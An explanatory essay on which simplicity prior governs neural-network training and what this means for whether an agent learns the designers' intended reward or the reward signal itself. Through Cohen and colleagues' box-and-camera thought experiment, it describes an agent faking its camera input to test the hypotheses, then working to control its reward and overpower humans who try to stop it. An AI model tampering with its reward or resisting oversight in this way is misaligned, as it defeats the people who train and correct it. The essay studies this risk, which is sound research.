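# Which notion of simplicity governs neural network training, and what it implies for reward hypotheses

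## Two explanations of a reward signal and the prior that separates them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation of its surroundings and a number, the reward. Over time it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Its designers choose the reward to track something they want, such as a won game or a satisfied customer, but the agent receives only the number. The agent has to form some account of where the number comes from, and a finite record of rewards always fits more than one account.

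A reward hypothesis is an explanation, held by or built into an agent, of what determines its reward. Which hypothesis a trained agent ends up with depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner settle on one solution rather than another when both fit the training data. Researchers usually describe the inductive bias of neural networks as a preference for simplicity, but they mean different things by the word. One view is that training favours short programs, and another is that it favours fast computation. A third view traces the bias to the network's architecture and the order in which it learns things. A fourth holds that reward mostly determines which solution is selected and that simplicity plays a minor role. The disagreement bears on whether an agent trained on human approval comes to pursue what people approve of or the approval signal itself.

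### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses a thought experiment to reduce the problem to two candidate explanations. A magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The designers want an agent to raise that number, so they point a camera at the box, run the picture through software that recognises digits, and pass the result to the agent as its reward. Cohen explained in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, that the magic box assumes away the difficulty of measuring what people care about, so nobody can blame a faulty measure for whatever goes wrong.

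Let b be the number on the box, c the number the camera reads, and r the reward. The distal model is the hypothesis that r = b, meaning that reward tracks a state of the world that the designers care about. The proximal model is the hypothesis that r = c, meaning that reward tracks the physical signal that reaches the agent. Cohen took the two terms from the philosophical problem of distal content, which is to explain why a perception is about a distant object rather than the nearer stimulus that the object causes. Other models use a signal even closer to the agent, such as the number sent down the wire after the software has read the digits, but these two are enough to show the difficulty.

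If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, b and c have been equal at every step, so both models reproduce the whole history of rewards without error. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probability under each hypothesis. Here that ratio is 1, so even a million more readings with a clear view of the box would leave the odds where the learner's prior set them.

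The two explanations predict different rewards once the box and the camera disagree. Suppose the box shows 0.3 and the agent puts a sheet of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the box. The camera reads 0.9, the agent receives a reward of 0.9, and the distal model, which predicted 0.3, is false. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter argue that a sufficiently advanced and rational agent should run this experiment if doing so risks little reward. From then on, it would work to raise and protect the camera's reading, whatever the box showed.

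Every reward the agent records has come through the camera, so the proximal model fits any record the agent could hold, and no experiment of the same sort could count against it. This is what Cohen and colleagues mean when they write that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was itself the goal.

One of the hosts of Hear This Idea suggested holding up the sheet of paper a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen answered that a slightly amended proximal model would fit again. If the designers press a button to void a reward, then reward equals the camera's number whenever nobody is pressing the button. The amendment makes the proximal model longer to state and leaves the distal model unchanged. Cohen thought designers might add such complications until the agent no longer considered the proximal model at all, and he wanted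 people to study whether that could work. If it did, it would work entirely through the prior, because both models would still fit the data and only the length of the proximal model would have changed.

### What Assumption 3 asks for

The argument rests on six assumptions about advanced agents. The first is that such an agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do. The second is that it plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. The third is that its prior is unlikely to have a large inductive bias against the proximal model in favour of the distal one. The fourth is that the agent would give up little by running an experiment to tell the two models apart. The last two concern whether an agent with enough options could secure control of its reward and whether it would beat the humans who tried to stop it.

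Assumption 3 is much weaker than the claim that the proximal model is simpler than the distal one. On Hear This Idea, Cohen said the models are probably "comparably plausible", or at least that the distal model does not start out far ahead. Suppose an agent thinks the distal model is a hundred times likelier. If it expects to act for years and would lose only a moment's reward by running the test with the sheet of paper, the test is still worth running, because the agent could learn what it should have been pursuing all along. The result will then count against the distal model, however confident the agent was beforehand. Only a very lopsided prior or a very short horizon makes the test a waste of effort, and Cohen accepts that some agents, such as a chess program, have such a prior.

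A critic therefore has to show more than that the distal model is somewhat simpler, because a modestly lower prior does not stop a rational agent from testing the proximal model. The prior matters more for an agent that never runs the test. Training may leave a network with fixed behavior and no tendency to experiment, and then even a small advantage in the prior could determine which model the network acts on.

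An agent may hold a reward hypothesis in an explicit world model, which predicts the results of its actions; in a learned value function, which estimates how much reward a situation will lead to; or only implicitly in the motivations of its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Some researchers, including Alex Turner, doubt that policies form reward hypotheses at all. The hosts of Hear This Idea presented their view to Cohen as the claim that reward selects among agents during training and need never become something an agent cares about.

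### Parameters, functions and the prior over functions

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, starts with random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the network's error, or raises its reward, on a sample of data. The parameters determine the network's function, which is the complete table of which output goes with which input. Many settings of the parameters can produce the same table. For example, swapping two units in a layer together with all their connections changes the list of parameters but leaves every output the same.

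Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied a network small enough that the possible functions can be counted. It takes seven bits as input and returns one bit, so there are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions. If the network is trained on 64 of the inputs until it makes no mistakes, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) still fit, because the answers on the other 64 inputs remain open. A learner that picks among these functions at random does no better than chance on those other inputs. Ordinary networks do much better when the target function is simple, so something besides the data must affect which function they learn.

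Every learner needs such a bias. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm makes restrictive assumptions, which lead to success in some circumstances and failure in others. The useful question about a learner is therefore which bias it has.

For a neural network, one answer comes from looking at what the network computes before it has learned anything. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f. As a formula,

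P(f) = ∫ I(θ, f) p(θ) dθ,

where p(θ) is the distribution from which the starting parameters θ come, and I(θ, f) is 1 if those parameters compute f and 0 if they do not. A function that takes up a large share of parameter space has a high prior; one that needs a rare combination of parameters has a low one. Mingard and colleagues estimated P(f) by brute force, drawing 100 million random sets of parameters and noting which function each of them computed.

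The earlier preprint of this work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, spells out what happens to the prior when data arrive. If the only demand is a perfect fit to a training set S, then each function either fits or fails, and the data give it a likelihood of 1 or 0. For a function that fits, Bayes' rule reduces to

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

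where P(S) is the combined prior of all the functions that fit. P(S) is the same for each of them, so every difference in probability among the survivors comes from P(f). The box and the camera have the same structure. A network that predicts reward from the box and a network that predicts it from the camera compute different functions, but the two functions differ only on inputs where box and camera disagree, and the training data contain none.

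The parallel is imperfect. Mingard and colleagues trained on a fixed set of labelled examples, whereas an acting agent partly chooses its own data and may produce the sheet of paper itself. Also, P(f) describes random draws of parameters, but gradient descent does not draw at random, and only experiments can show how closely its results follow P(f).

### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

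P(f) depends on the network's architecture and how its starting parameters are set. An older theory, which does not involve networks, ranks hypotheses by the length of the shortest computer program that can state them. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen universal computer, a machine that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Its complexity also cannot be much greater than its length. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (Vitányi, 2012) gives an upper bound on K(x) of the string's length, plus twice the logarithm of that length, plus a constant. To measure a hypothesis this way, one writes it as a program, such as one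 that takes a history of events and outputs the predicted reward.

The words "on a chosen universal computer" matter because a program that is short in one language can be long in another. The invariance theorem, stated in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), limits this difference. For any two universal computers, the two values of K(x) differ by at most a constant c that does not depend on x. The constant reflects the length of the program that makes one computer imitate the other. It hardly matters for very long strings, but it can matter a great deal when comparing two similar hypotheses.

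Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the computer also has y as an input. By the chain rule, which Vitányi states with care about constants, the complexity of x and y together equals K(y) plus the complexity of x given the shortest program for y, up to a constant. If y is a world model and x is a reward hypothesis, the rule separates the complexity of describing the world from the additional complexity of specifying where reward comes from. Cohen's reason for believing Assumption 3 relies on this conditional complexity. He told Hear This Idea that an agent whose work requires it to understand computers, cameras and the infrastructure around them can represent the proximal model with little added complexity. A detailed world model already includes the camera and its wiring, which would take a long program to describe from scratch.

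The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^-n. This is the chance that a series of fair coin tosses would spell out that program for a universal computer to read. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) defines the probability of a string x as the sum of these weights over all programs whose output begins with x. To predict the next bit, one divides the probability of the extended string by the probability of the string so far. The weights sum to at most 1 because the theory uses computers for which no program is the beginning of another. The prior ignores how long a program runs, whereas the speed prior also penalizes running time.

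Leonid Levin proved that the weights of all the programs that output exactly x sum to 2^-K(x), up to a constant factor, so the shortest program carries a fixed share of the total. Authors therefore often write the prior as 2^-K. Vitányi extends the theorem to the conditional case. According to *A Short Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity* (2010), Solomonoff wanted to fill a gap in Bayes' rule, which needs a prior even though usually nobody knows what it should be.

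Suppose hypothesis A takes 100 bits to state, hypothesis B takes 110, and both fit every reward so far. Their weights are 2^-100 and 2^-110, so A is 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable as B, and remains so as long as both keep fitting. These lengths depend on the computer used to define them. If the constant c between two computers is 6 bits, switching from one to the other may make A 6 bits longer and B 6 bits shorter, which would leave B shorter than A by 2 bits. A claim that one reward hypothesis is "simpler" by a few bits is therefore definite only relative to a specified computer. In a neural network, the architecture would presumably have to serve as that computer.

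### Prediction, action and the choice of computer

If a learner only predicts, this dependence does limited harm. Sterkenburg gives a bound for a predictor that mixes many hypotheses and gives hypothesis i a starting weight of w(i). Each prediction's score is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. On any sequence, the mixture's total score exceeds hypothesis i's by at most −log w(i). With weights of 2^-K, the excess is at most K bits over the whole future, and switching to another computer changes that bound only by a constant.

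An agent that acts has no such protection. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that a bad choice of computer can permanently ruin AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learner that combines a universal prior of Solomonoff's kind with perfect planning. The paper's "dogmatic prior" takes any computable policy and assigns a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. While the agent follows the policy, it sees no evidence against this environment, so the weight never falls. The agent departs from the policy only if it expects the policy to earn less than some small threshold.

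The distortion can look small when measured in bits. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a threshold of one in a thousand, programs for the original computer need at most 10 extra bits to run on the altered one. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on how complex the original computer and the favoured policy are. Leike and Hutter regard the computers in their proofs as unnatural, but report that attempts to say which computers are natural have failed. They also note that adding an exploration component to the agent can ease the problem.

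Holding up a sheet of paper in front of the camera is the kind of exploratory action that a dogmatic prior suppresses. A prior can do this without any bias against the proximal model, as long as it makes unfamiliar actions look disastrous. An agent with such a prior could satisfy Assumption 3 and still never run the test, because it would expect to lose too much reward by doing so. Assumption 4 would then fail. The prior therefore affects two parts of Cohen's argument, namely how the agent ranks the two models and how much reward it expects to lose by testing them.

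A trained network cannot be a perfect Solomonoff predictor. Sterkenburg traces this to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence that it never learns to predict, by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. A predictor that eventually learns every computable pattern must therefore be uncomputable, and a network, which is computable, can at best approximate it. Sterkenburg accordingly criticizes treating Solomonoff's theory as an ideal for machine learning.

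K(x) is uncomputable too, so researchers who want to know whether networks favour functions of low complexity must use a substitute measure. Mingard and colleagues write a function's 128 answers as a string of bits and apply a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by exploiting its repetitions. They report that other complexity measures give similar results.

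## The view that training favours short programs

On this view, training a network is roughly like drawing functions from the Solomonoff prior until one fits the data. Each function that fits would turn up with probability proportional to 2^-K. This requires that networks with random parameters compute simple functions far more often than complex ones, and that gradient descent arrive at functions in roughly the same proportions as random sampling.

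### Why random parameters should give simple functions

In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis published a general result about input-output maps. It concerns the probability P(x) that a procedure g, given a random input, produces the output x. For a neural network, the input is the list of parameters. g loads them into the architecture and runs the network on every possible question, and the output x is the resulting table of answers.

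The argument turns a high probability into a short description. Anyone who knows g and the size n of its input can run g on every input and work out P(x) for every output. They can then give each output a code word, with the shortest words for the commonest outputs, much as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter E. By a standard result of information theory, the word for x needs only about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. A program that contains g, n and this word can rebuild x, so

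K(x) ≤ K(g) + K(n) + log₂(1/P(x)) + a constant.

Moving the terms around gives a limit on the probability:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + K(g) + K(n) + constant).

If the map is simple, K(g) and K(n) are small compared with K(x), and the limit halves with each extra bit of complexity. The description of an output that appears once in a thousand draws can be at most about ten bits longer than the description of the map.

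In practice, researchers replace K with a computable estimate K̃ and allow for a change of scale. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied the result to networks in this form:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on the function f. This is the simplicity-bias bound. It requires a map that is simple and nonlinear, with many possible outputs and many more inputs than outputs. Networks seem to qualify. The information needed to describe an architecture grows only with the logarithm of the number of input bits, whereas a typical function of seven bits already takes 128 bits to write down. The map must also not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, because a compression program would wrongly score them as complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues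 call this the least understood of the conditions.

The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so it prevents complex functions from being common but allows simple functions to be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that it does not prove that any particular map is biased, but reply that the outputs random sampling produces usually lie close to the bound. The typical random network therefore follows the 2^-K pattern, though some simple functions may still hardly ever appear.

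The Solomonoff prior has no such gaps because, as *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) points out, a single short program for an output is enough to guarantee that output a minimum probability. A universal computer runs that program whenever it is drawn at random, but a network may have no efficient way to express it. For example, a very short program can compute parity, or whether the number of ones in the input is odd. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so a network biased towards low sensitivity would seldom compute it. Similarly, a reward hypothesis with a short description could be rare among random networks if the architecture expresses it inefficiently.

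### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one output bit. They drew up to 10^10 random sets of parameters and counted how often each function came up. When they ranked the functions by frequency, the curve followed Zipf's law, under which the frequency of an item is inversely proportional to its rank. The formula has no adjustable numbers:

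P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128),

where r is the rank. It gives the commonest function a probability of about 1 in 89, whereas a uniform choice among the 2^128 functions would give each one about 3 × 10^-39. If the law holds all the way down, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10^10 can reach only the first ten of these, so the rest is extrapolation.

Every high-probability function had a low Lempel-Ziv score. Whether the parameters were drawn from a bell curve or a uniform distribution, and how widely they were spread, made very little difference.

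The Lempel-Ziv method reads the function's 128 answers from left to right and counts how many new "words" it needs to build the string from pieces that have already appeared. It repeats this from right to left, averages the two counts and multiplies the average by log₂ 128, which is 7, to get the score. A string of 128 zeros gets a fixed score of 7, and a string that averages twelve words scores 84. Scores therefore move in steps of 3.5, which is coarse for comparing hypotheses that differ by a few bits. The score also depends on the order of the inputs, and some strings with plenty of structure receive the maximum score.

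Several results from Valle Pérez and colleagues count against this objection. Functions were also less probable when the smallest logical expression that computes them was larger, and when they scored higher on two measures of how often the output changes when the input changes slightly. To check whether the Lempel-Ziv score merely picks out functions that give nearly the same answer everywhere, the researchers tested target functions whose outputs were half zeros and half ones. The trained network still made more errors on the more complex ones. Networks also generalized better than chance on some structured functions with the maximum Lempel-Ziv score, which the researchers take as a sign that the networks' bias follows something closer to true Kolmogorov complexity.

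If probability correlates with both sensitivity and compressibility, the experiment cannot show which of them drives the network's bias, and the two can rank a pair of reward hypotheses differently. The evidence from a larger network has the same weakness. The paper took 1,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and estimated how probable various labellings of them were under a random convolutional network, a type designed for images. Probability correlated closely with a complexity measure called the critical sample ratio. But that ratio is the share of inputs with a differently labelled input nearby, so the correlation provides little evidence about program length.

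Sterkenburg's more basic worry is that any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so every predictor has some simplicity bias. The claim that networks favour simplicity is therefore empty until someone specifies the measure. The Oxford group chose one in advance, so its finding has content, but strictly the finding is about Lempel-Ziv scores on short strings.

A strong prior also helps explain why limited data is enough. Let P(S) be the chance that a random network fits the whole training set S, and m the number of examples. A theorem from statistical learning theory bounds the expected error on new examples at roughly ln(1/P(S))/m, provided the learner samples from the prior and keeps only what fits S. With 10,000 training images of handwritten digits, Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 13.4% for a convolutional network whose actual error was 2.3%.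 On CIFAR10, the bound was 48.5% and the actual error was 32.0%.

The first limit corresponds to a P(S) of very roughly 10^-600, which is far higher than the probability of about 10^-3010 that coin tosses would match all 10,000 labels. When the researchers replaced more and more of the true labels with random ones, P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude and the actual errors rose, as the theorem predicts.

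### Whether gradient descent follows the prior

This theorem assumes random sampling, so applying it to a trained network also requires assuming that SGD picks roughly evenly from the parameter settings that give zero training error.

The 2018 paper reports an early check in which the small network was trained on 118 of the 128 inputs. The probability that training found a given function closely matched its probability under random sampling, with some scatter. However, plain SGD often failed to fit the training data, so the researchers used Adam, a popular variant, and their own version, which concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. The match was also significantly worse when they assumed a narrower spread for the random parameters.

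Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the comparison on larger networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They repeated the training a million times from different random starts, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They defined the network's function as its list of answers on 100 further images, which leaves 2^100 (about 10^30) functions that fit the training data. They then counted how often each function came up.

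For the other side of the comparison they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes exactly how the outputs of a randomly drawn network vary when its layers are infinitely wide. They conditioned it on the training images and drew a million functions from it. The results were close:

- The two samples had 913 functions in common. These made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the draws from the Gaussian process.
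- A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method, and they were the same functions.
- For these common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten.
- The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

This agreement is impressive because the two methods could have disagreed far more. More than half of the 10^30 functions get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong. Both methods almost always produce functions from that tiny fraction. The group found similar correlations for images of clothing, film reviews and a small set of radar measurements, and for several variants of SGD. It concluded that the prior is the main factor determining which functions training finds, and that the choice of optimizer and its settings has a second-order effect.

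A second-order difference can still matter. If SGD's probabilities for two functions are each off by a factor of ten, in opposite directions, the odds between them shift by a factor of 100, or nearly seven bits. A shift of that size could reverse a five-bit advantage for one reward hypothesis over another, but not a 50-bit advantage.

The method also can assess only functions common enough to recur. For the film reviews, the researchers removed the most frequent words and used just 50 test reviews so that individual functions would appear often enough to be counted. Mingard and colleagues say it is a conjecture that SGD follows the prior for rarer functions. They also mention other researchers' work that found larger differences when simulating finite-width networks instead of using the infinite-width approximation.

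Later experiments gave conflicting results. In 2024 Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and the resulting networks generalized worse than networks trained with SGD. In 2026 Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular simulation on larger training sets and found that typical random solutions often did as well as SGD or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suspected that the size of the training set explained the difference.

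Guessing weights quickly becomes hopeless as the data grow, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a technique from statistical physics. It moves through the possible weight settings and keeps a running penalty for each combination of training and test accuracy it has visited. The penalties grow until it visits all combinations about equally often, and their final sizes show how many weight settings produce each combination. To keep this feasible, the team studied networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 parameters and weights that can take only two values. Some runs still took more than three weeks.

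The table gives the number of percentage points by which SGD beat a typical random solution on test images.

| Data and network | 30 training examples | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

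SGD's advantage shrank a good deal between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600 it shrank in three cases and grew slightly in the other three, so these results don't show that it would vanish. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They also caution that networks with two-valued weights differ from ordinary ones.

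This is only mildly reassuring for an agent choosing between the box and the camera. The gap closed because additional images ruled out more of the functions that did badly on similar images. But additional readings with a clear view of the box rule out neither reward hypothesis. However long the agent trains, it is like a learner with very little data when it comes to which hypothesis the network holds, and SGD and random sampling differed most when there was little data.

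### Why the bias has to be about as strong as 2^-K

In their paper on the inbuilt Occam's razor, Mingard and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in much of the earlier work. Researchers could rarely change the strength of the simplicity bias, so they could not show that it caused good generalization. The group found a way to change it in networks whose units use tanh, an S-shaped function. The quantity σ_w sets the spread of the random weights. As it increases, such a network enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and its preference for simple functions weakens.

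The network that learned the seven-bit functions had ten layers of 40 units. The researchers estimated its prior for values of σ_w from 1 to 8. For each target function, they then trained the network from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. Networks with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than those with σ_w = 1 on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. With σ_w = 1, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target, while networks with σ_w = 8 usually learned functions more complex than the target.

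What makes this surprising is that the σ_w = 8 network still strongly prefers simple functions. By the group's estimate, its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. That turns out to be too weak, because complex functions are so much more numerous. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, since each extra bit of description doubles the number of things one can describe. The chance of drawing some function of complexity K is the number of such functions times the probability of each:

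2^K × 2^-K = 1.

The growth and the bias cancel, so every level of complexity is about equally likely. The group found such a nearly flat distribution over complexity for σ_w = 1.

Suppose instead that the probability of a function falls as 2^(−0.9K). The functions at each complexity level then have a combined weight of 2^(0.1K), so functions of complexity 120 are together 2^10, or about a thousand, times as likely as functions of complexity 20. Such a learner clearly favours the simpler of any two individual functions, yet it nearly always draws a complex one. In a further test with 100 training inputs and the same target, 10,000 runs with σ_w = 1 produced no solutions with a complexity much above 70, and 10,000 runs with σ_w = 8 produced none much below 70.

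When applied to reward hypotheses, the calculation should compare the total weights of two groups of functions. Many slightly different functions count as the proximal model, which predicts reward from the camera, and many count as predicting reward from the box. A group with a longer shortest description can offset that disadvantage if it has enough members.

Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict the result of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a chance of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random examples. With ε = 0.1 and m = 64, the chance is about 1 in 850. For each level of complexity, the team calculated this chance from the most accurate functions and multiplied it by the level's weight in the prior. The predictions matched the main features of what the SGD-trained networks learned, across several targets and training set sizes.

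This is the best evidence that the prior over functions causes networks to generalize, but it does not isolate the effect of program length. Raising σ_w makes the outputs both less compressible and more sensitive to small changes in the input, so either effect could have caused the extra errors. The group also failed to make the bias much stronger than 2^-K, so it could not test whether a stronger bias would do better or worse.

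As expected, networks with a larger σ_w generalized worse on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR10, and the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank when the researchers replaced a quarter or half of the MNIST labels with wrong ones. But they had to use the critical sample ratio again for images. Also, good generalization is evidence of a simplicity bias only if the target is simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) observes that this family of explanations presupposes that simpler models are better. With Boolean functions, the researchers chose the targets and could measure how simple they were, but for images they had to rely on the common belief that such data are fairly simple.

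The group claims less than the slogan that networks are Solomonoff inductors. The 2023 preprint left open whether the connection is "superficial or profound" and described simplicity as one of many inductive biases that networks probably have. The published version adds that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer introduces.

### From spare bits to spare parameters

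The bound explains why common functions must be simple, but it gives a learner no guarantee on inputs unlike those it trained on. In 2025 Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, derived such a guarantee by connecting Solomonoff induction to singular learning theory.

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions. It calculates the learner's expected error from how fast the volume of settings that nearly match a solution shrinks as the required match gets closer. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that neural networks need such a theory because classical treatments of description length assume that every parameter setting gives a different distribution of predictions, which is false for networks.

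Bushnaq starts with a learner that mixes all programs exactly N bits long, giving them equal weight. This learner still favours simple programs, entirely because they leave some bits unused. If a program needs only K bits to do its work, the other N − K bits can take any values. So 2^(N−K) of the 2^N programs do the same thing, and together they have a 2^-K share of the weight.

It follows, as in Solomonoff induction, that the learner's total error exceeds that of the program generating the data by at most K bits. The proof requires no assumption about where the inputs come from. Standard singular learning theory, by contrast, assumes that every input comes independently from one fixed distribution, which makes it hard to apply when conditions change after training.

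Next Bushnaq makes the learner computable by limiting the memory and the number of steps each program may use. This weakens the guarantee, because the program that generates the data may now be too slow to be included. For any program within the limits, the learner's total error is at most that program's total error plus the program's length in bits. The learner therefore does well if some short program within the limits predicts well.

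Finally he replaces programs with parameter settings, and sums with integrals. The learner starts with equal weight on every point in a region of parameter space of volume V. Pick any setting w, and let V(w, ε) be the volume of settings whose predictions match those of w to within ε bits on every possible input. After n predictions,

total error ≤ error of w + nε + log₂(V / V(w, ε)).

The last term takes the place of program length. If one part in 2^50 of the region computes nearly the same function as w, the term is 50 bits. Parameters that can change without affecting the network's predictions correspond to the spare bits. Because the match has to hold on every input, including inputs unlike the training data, the guarantee still holds when conditions change. This requirement also makes the matching volume smaller, and the number of bits larger, than in singular learning theory, which uses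 an average over familiar inputs.

The guarantee is less reassuring about the box and the camera than it sounds, because it limits the total error of a learner that keeps updating. Suppose reward depends on the box, but the prior favours the camera by ten bits. Both explanations fit equally well until they first disagree. The learner then makes a mistake that adds about ten bits to its total error, and corrects itself. A network whose parameters are fixed after training would not correct itself, and could repeat the mistake for as long as people used it. The derivation also assumes Bayesian learning, so the earlier points about the difference between SGD and random sampling apply here too.

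Singular learning theory also faces a more general objection as an explanation of why networks generalize. It shows that a Bayesian learner prefers functions that occupy a large volume of parameter space, but not that those functions are simple or resemble anything in the world. The mathematics would apply equally well to a model whose largest volumes belonged to useless functions, and that model would generalize badly on real problems. Actual networks succeed because their architectures give the large volumes to functions that suit the world, but the theory takes the architecture as given. Pakman and colleagues make a similar complaint about explanations that appeal to volume alone. Which solutions generalize well depends on the data outside the training set, and they consider the simplicity of the prior the more basic fact.

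Bushnaq states the missing step as two conjectures. The first is that a learner based on programs can do nearly as well as any network, apart from a penalty for describing the architecture. He expects something like this to be true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate a network. The second is that a learner based on a network can do nearly as well as any program, apart from a penalty for describing the computer. He thinks this is false for architectures in general. The derivation covers any function with adjustable numbers, including a family of polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave like random programs.

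Even with architectures that can simulate a computer, he found it hard to stop the unused parameters from interfering with the simulated program, and his attempted proofs kept ending with a factor that multiplied the program's length. This factor matters more than the fixed constant that comes from switching between two computers, because a multiplier of three could increase a gap of ten bits to thirty.

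### Deep learning as program synthesis

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from examples of what it should do. Some researchers argue that deep learning works because it is a form of program synthesis. A network's parameters can encode either an algorithm or a table of memorized answers. A compact algorithm requires fewer parameters to have exact values, so it occupies a larger volume of parameter space than the table, and training is more likely to end there. The best-known illustration is grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and much later, without new data, starts answering unseen ones correctly. Researchers have analysed networks trained on tasks such as addition on a clock face and found that they contain a compact procedure for computing the sum.

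Grokking usually depends on weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks the weights a little at every step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a result that may explain why it helps. The proof concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block of computation again and again with a growing memory and can therefore run any program. Each weight is a multiple of some smallest step δ. Let N(f) be the smallest total size of the weights, measured in these steps, with which such a network can compute the function f. As functions become more complex,

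N(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

meaning that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. A single nonzero weight stores very little in its value, but its position in a large grid of zeros carries about log₂ K bits, so about K / log₂ K nonzero weights can store a program of K bits. Conversely, any such network can be written as a program that lists the positions of its nonzero weights. If the formula already held at that size, a function whose shortest program is a million bits long would need about 50,000 nonzero weights. If the strength of weight decay is tuned to the task's complexity, the best possible solution compresses the data nearly as well as the best explanation under a 2^-K prior.

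This is the closest that theory has come to the short-program view, but it still does not rank two reward hypotheses. A ratio that approaches 1 allows differences of many bits when K is large, so the theorem cannot separate explanations whose lengths differ by ten bits. It describes the network with the lowest possible penalized error and does not show that gradient descent finds it. Musat also examined whether random weights in these networks give a prior like Solomonoff's, and the partial answer was no. If the weights are drawn independently and the network grows without limit, either almost no networks have small weights or almost all networks never output anything.

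In small Boolean networks, random parameters produce a given function with a probability of about 2^-K̃, but this finding does not obviously carry over to architectures that can run any program. Advocates of the program-synthesis argument also need to explain why a search that moves in small steps should find good programs at all. A compact algorithm may occupy a large volume of parameter space and still have no downhill path to it from the network's starting point.

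An ordinary network also performs a fixed number of steps for each answer. It cannot run a program that needs more steps, however short the program is, unless it can write down intermediate results and read them back, as language models do when they reason in text. Bushnaq's derivation similarly gives no weight to programs that exceed its limits. It compares programs within those limits by length alone, even if one is a thousand times faster than another.

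## The view that training favours fast computation

Unlike the Solomonoff prior, a speed prior favours the faster of two programs of equal length. A network can perform only a fixed number of steps for each answer, and researchers disagree about whether gradient descent also favours faster computation within that limit. Some alignment researchers have hoped to use this limit, or a stricter one, to influence which goals a model ends up with.

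### Levin's measure and Schmidhuber's prior

Leonid Levin's measure Kt charges for both length and time. If a program p is |p| bits long and takes t steps to output x, then

cost = |p| + log₂ t,

and Kt(x) is the lowest cost of any program that outputs x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

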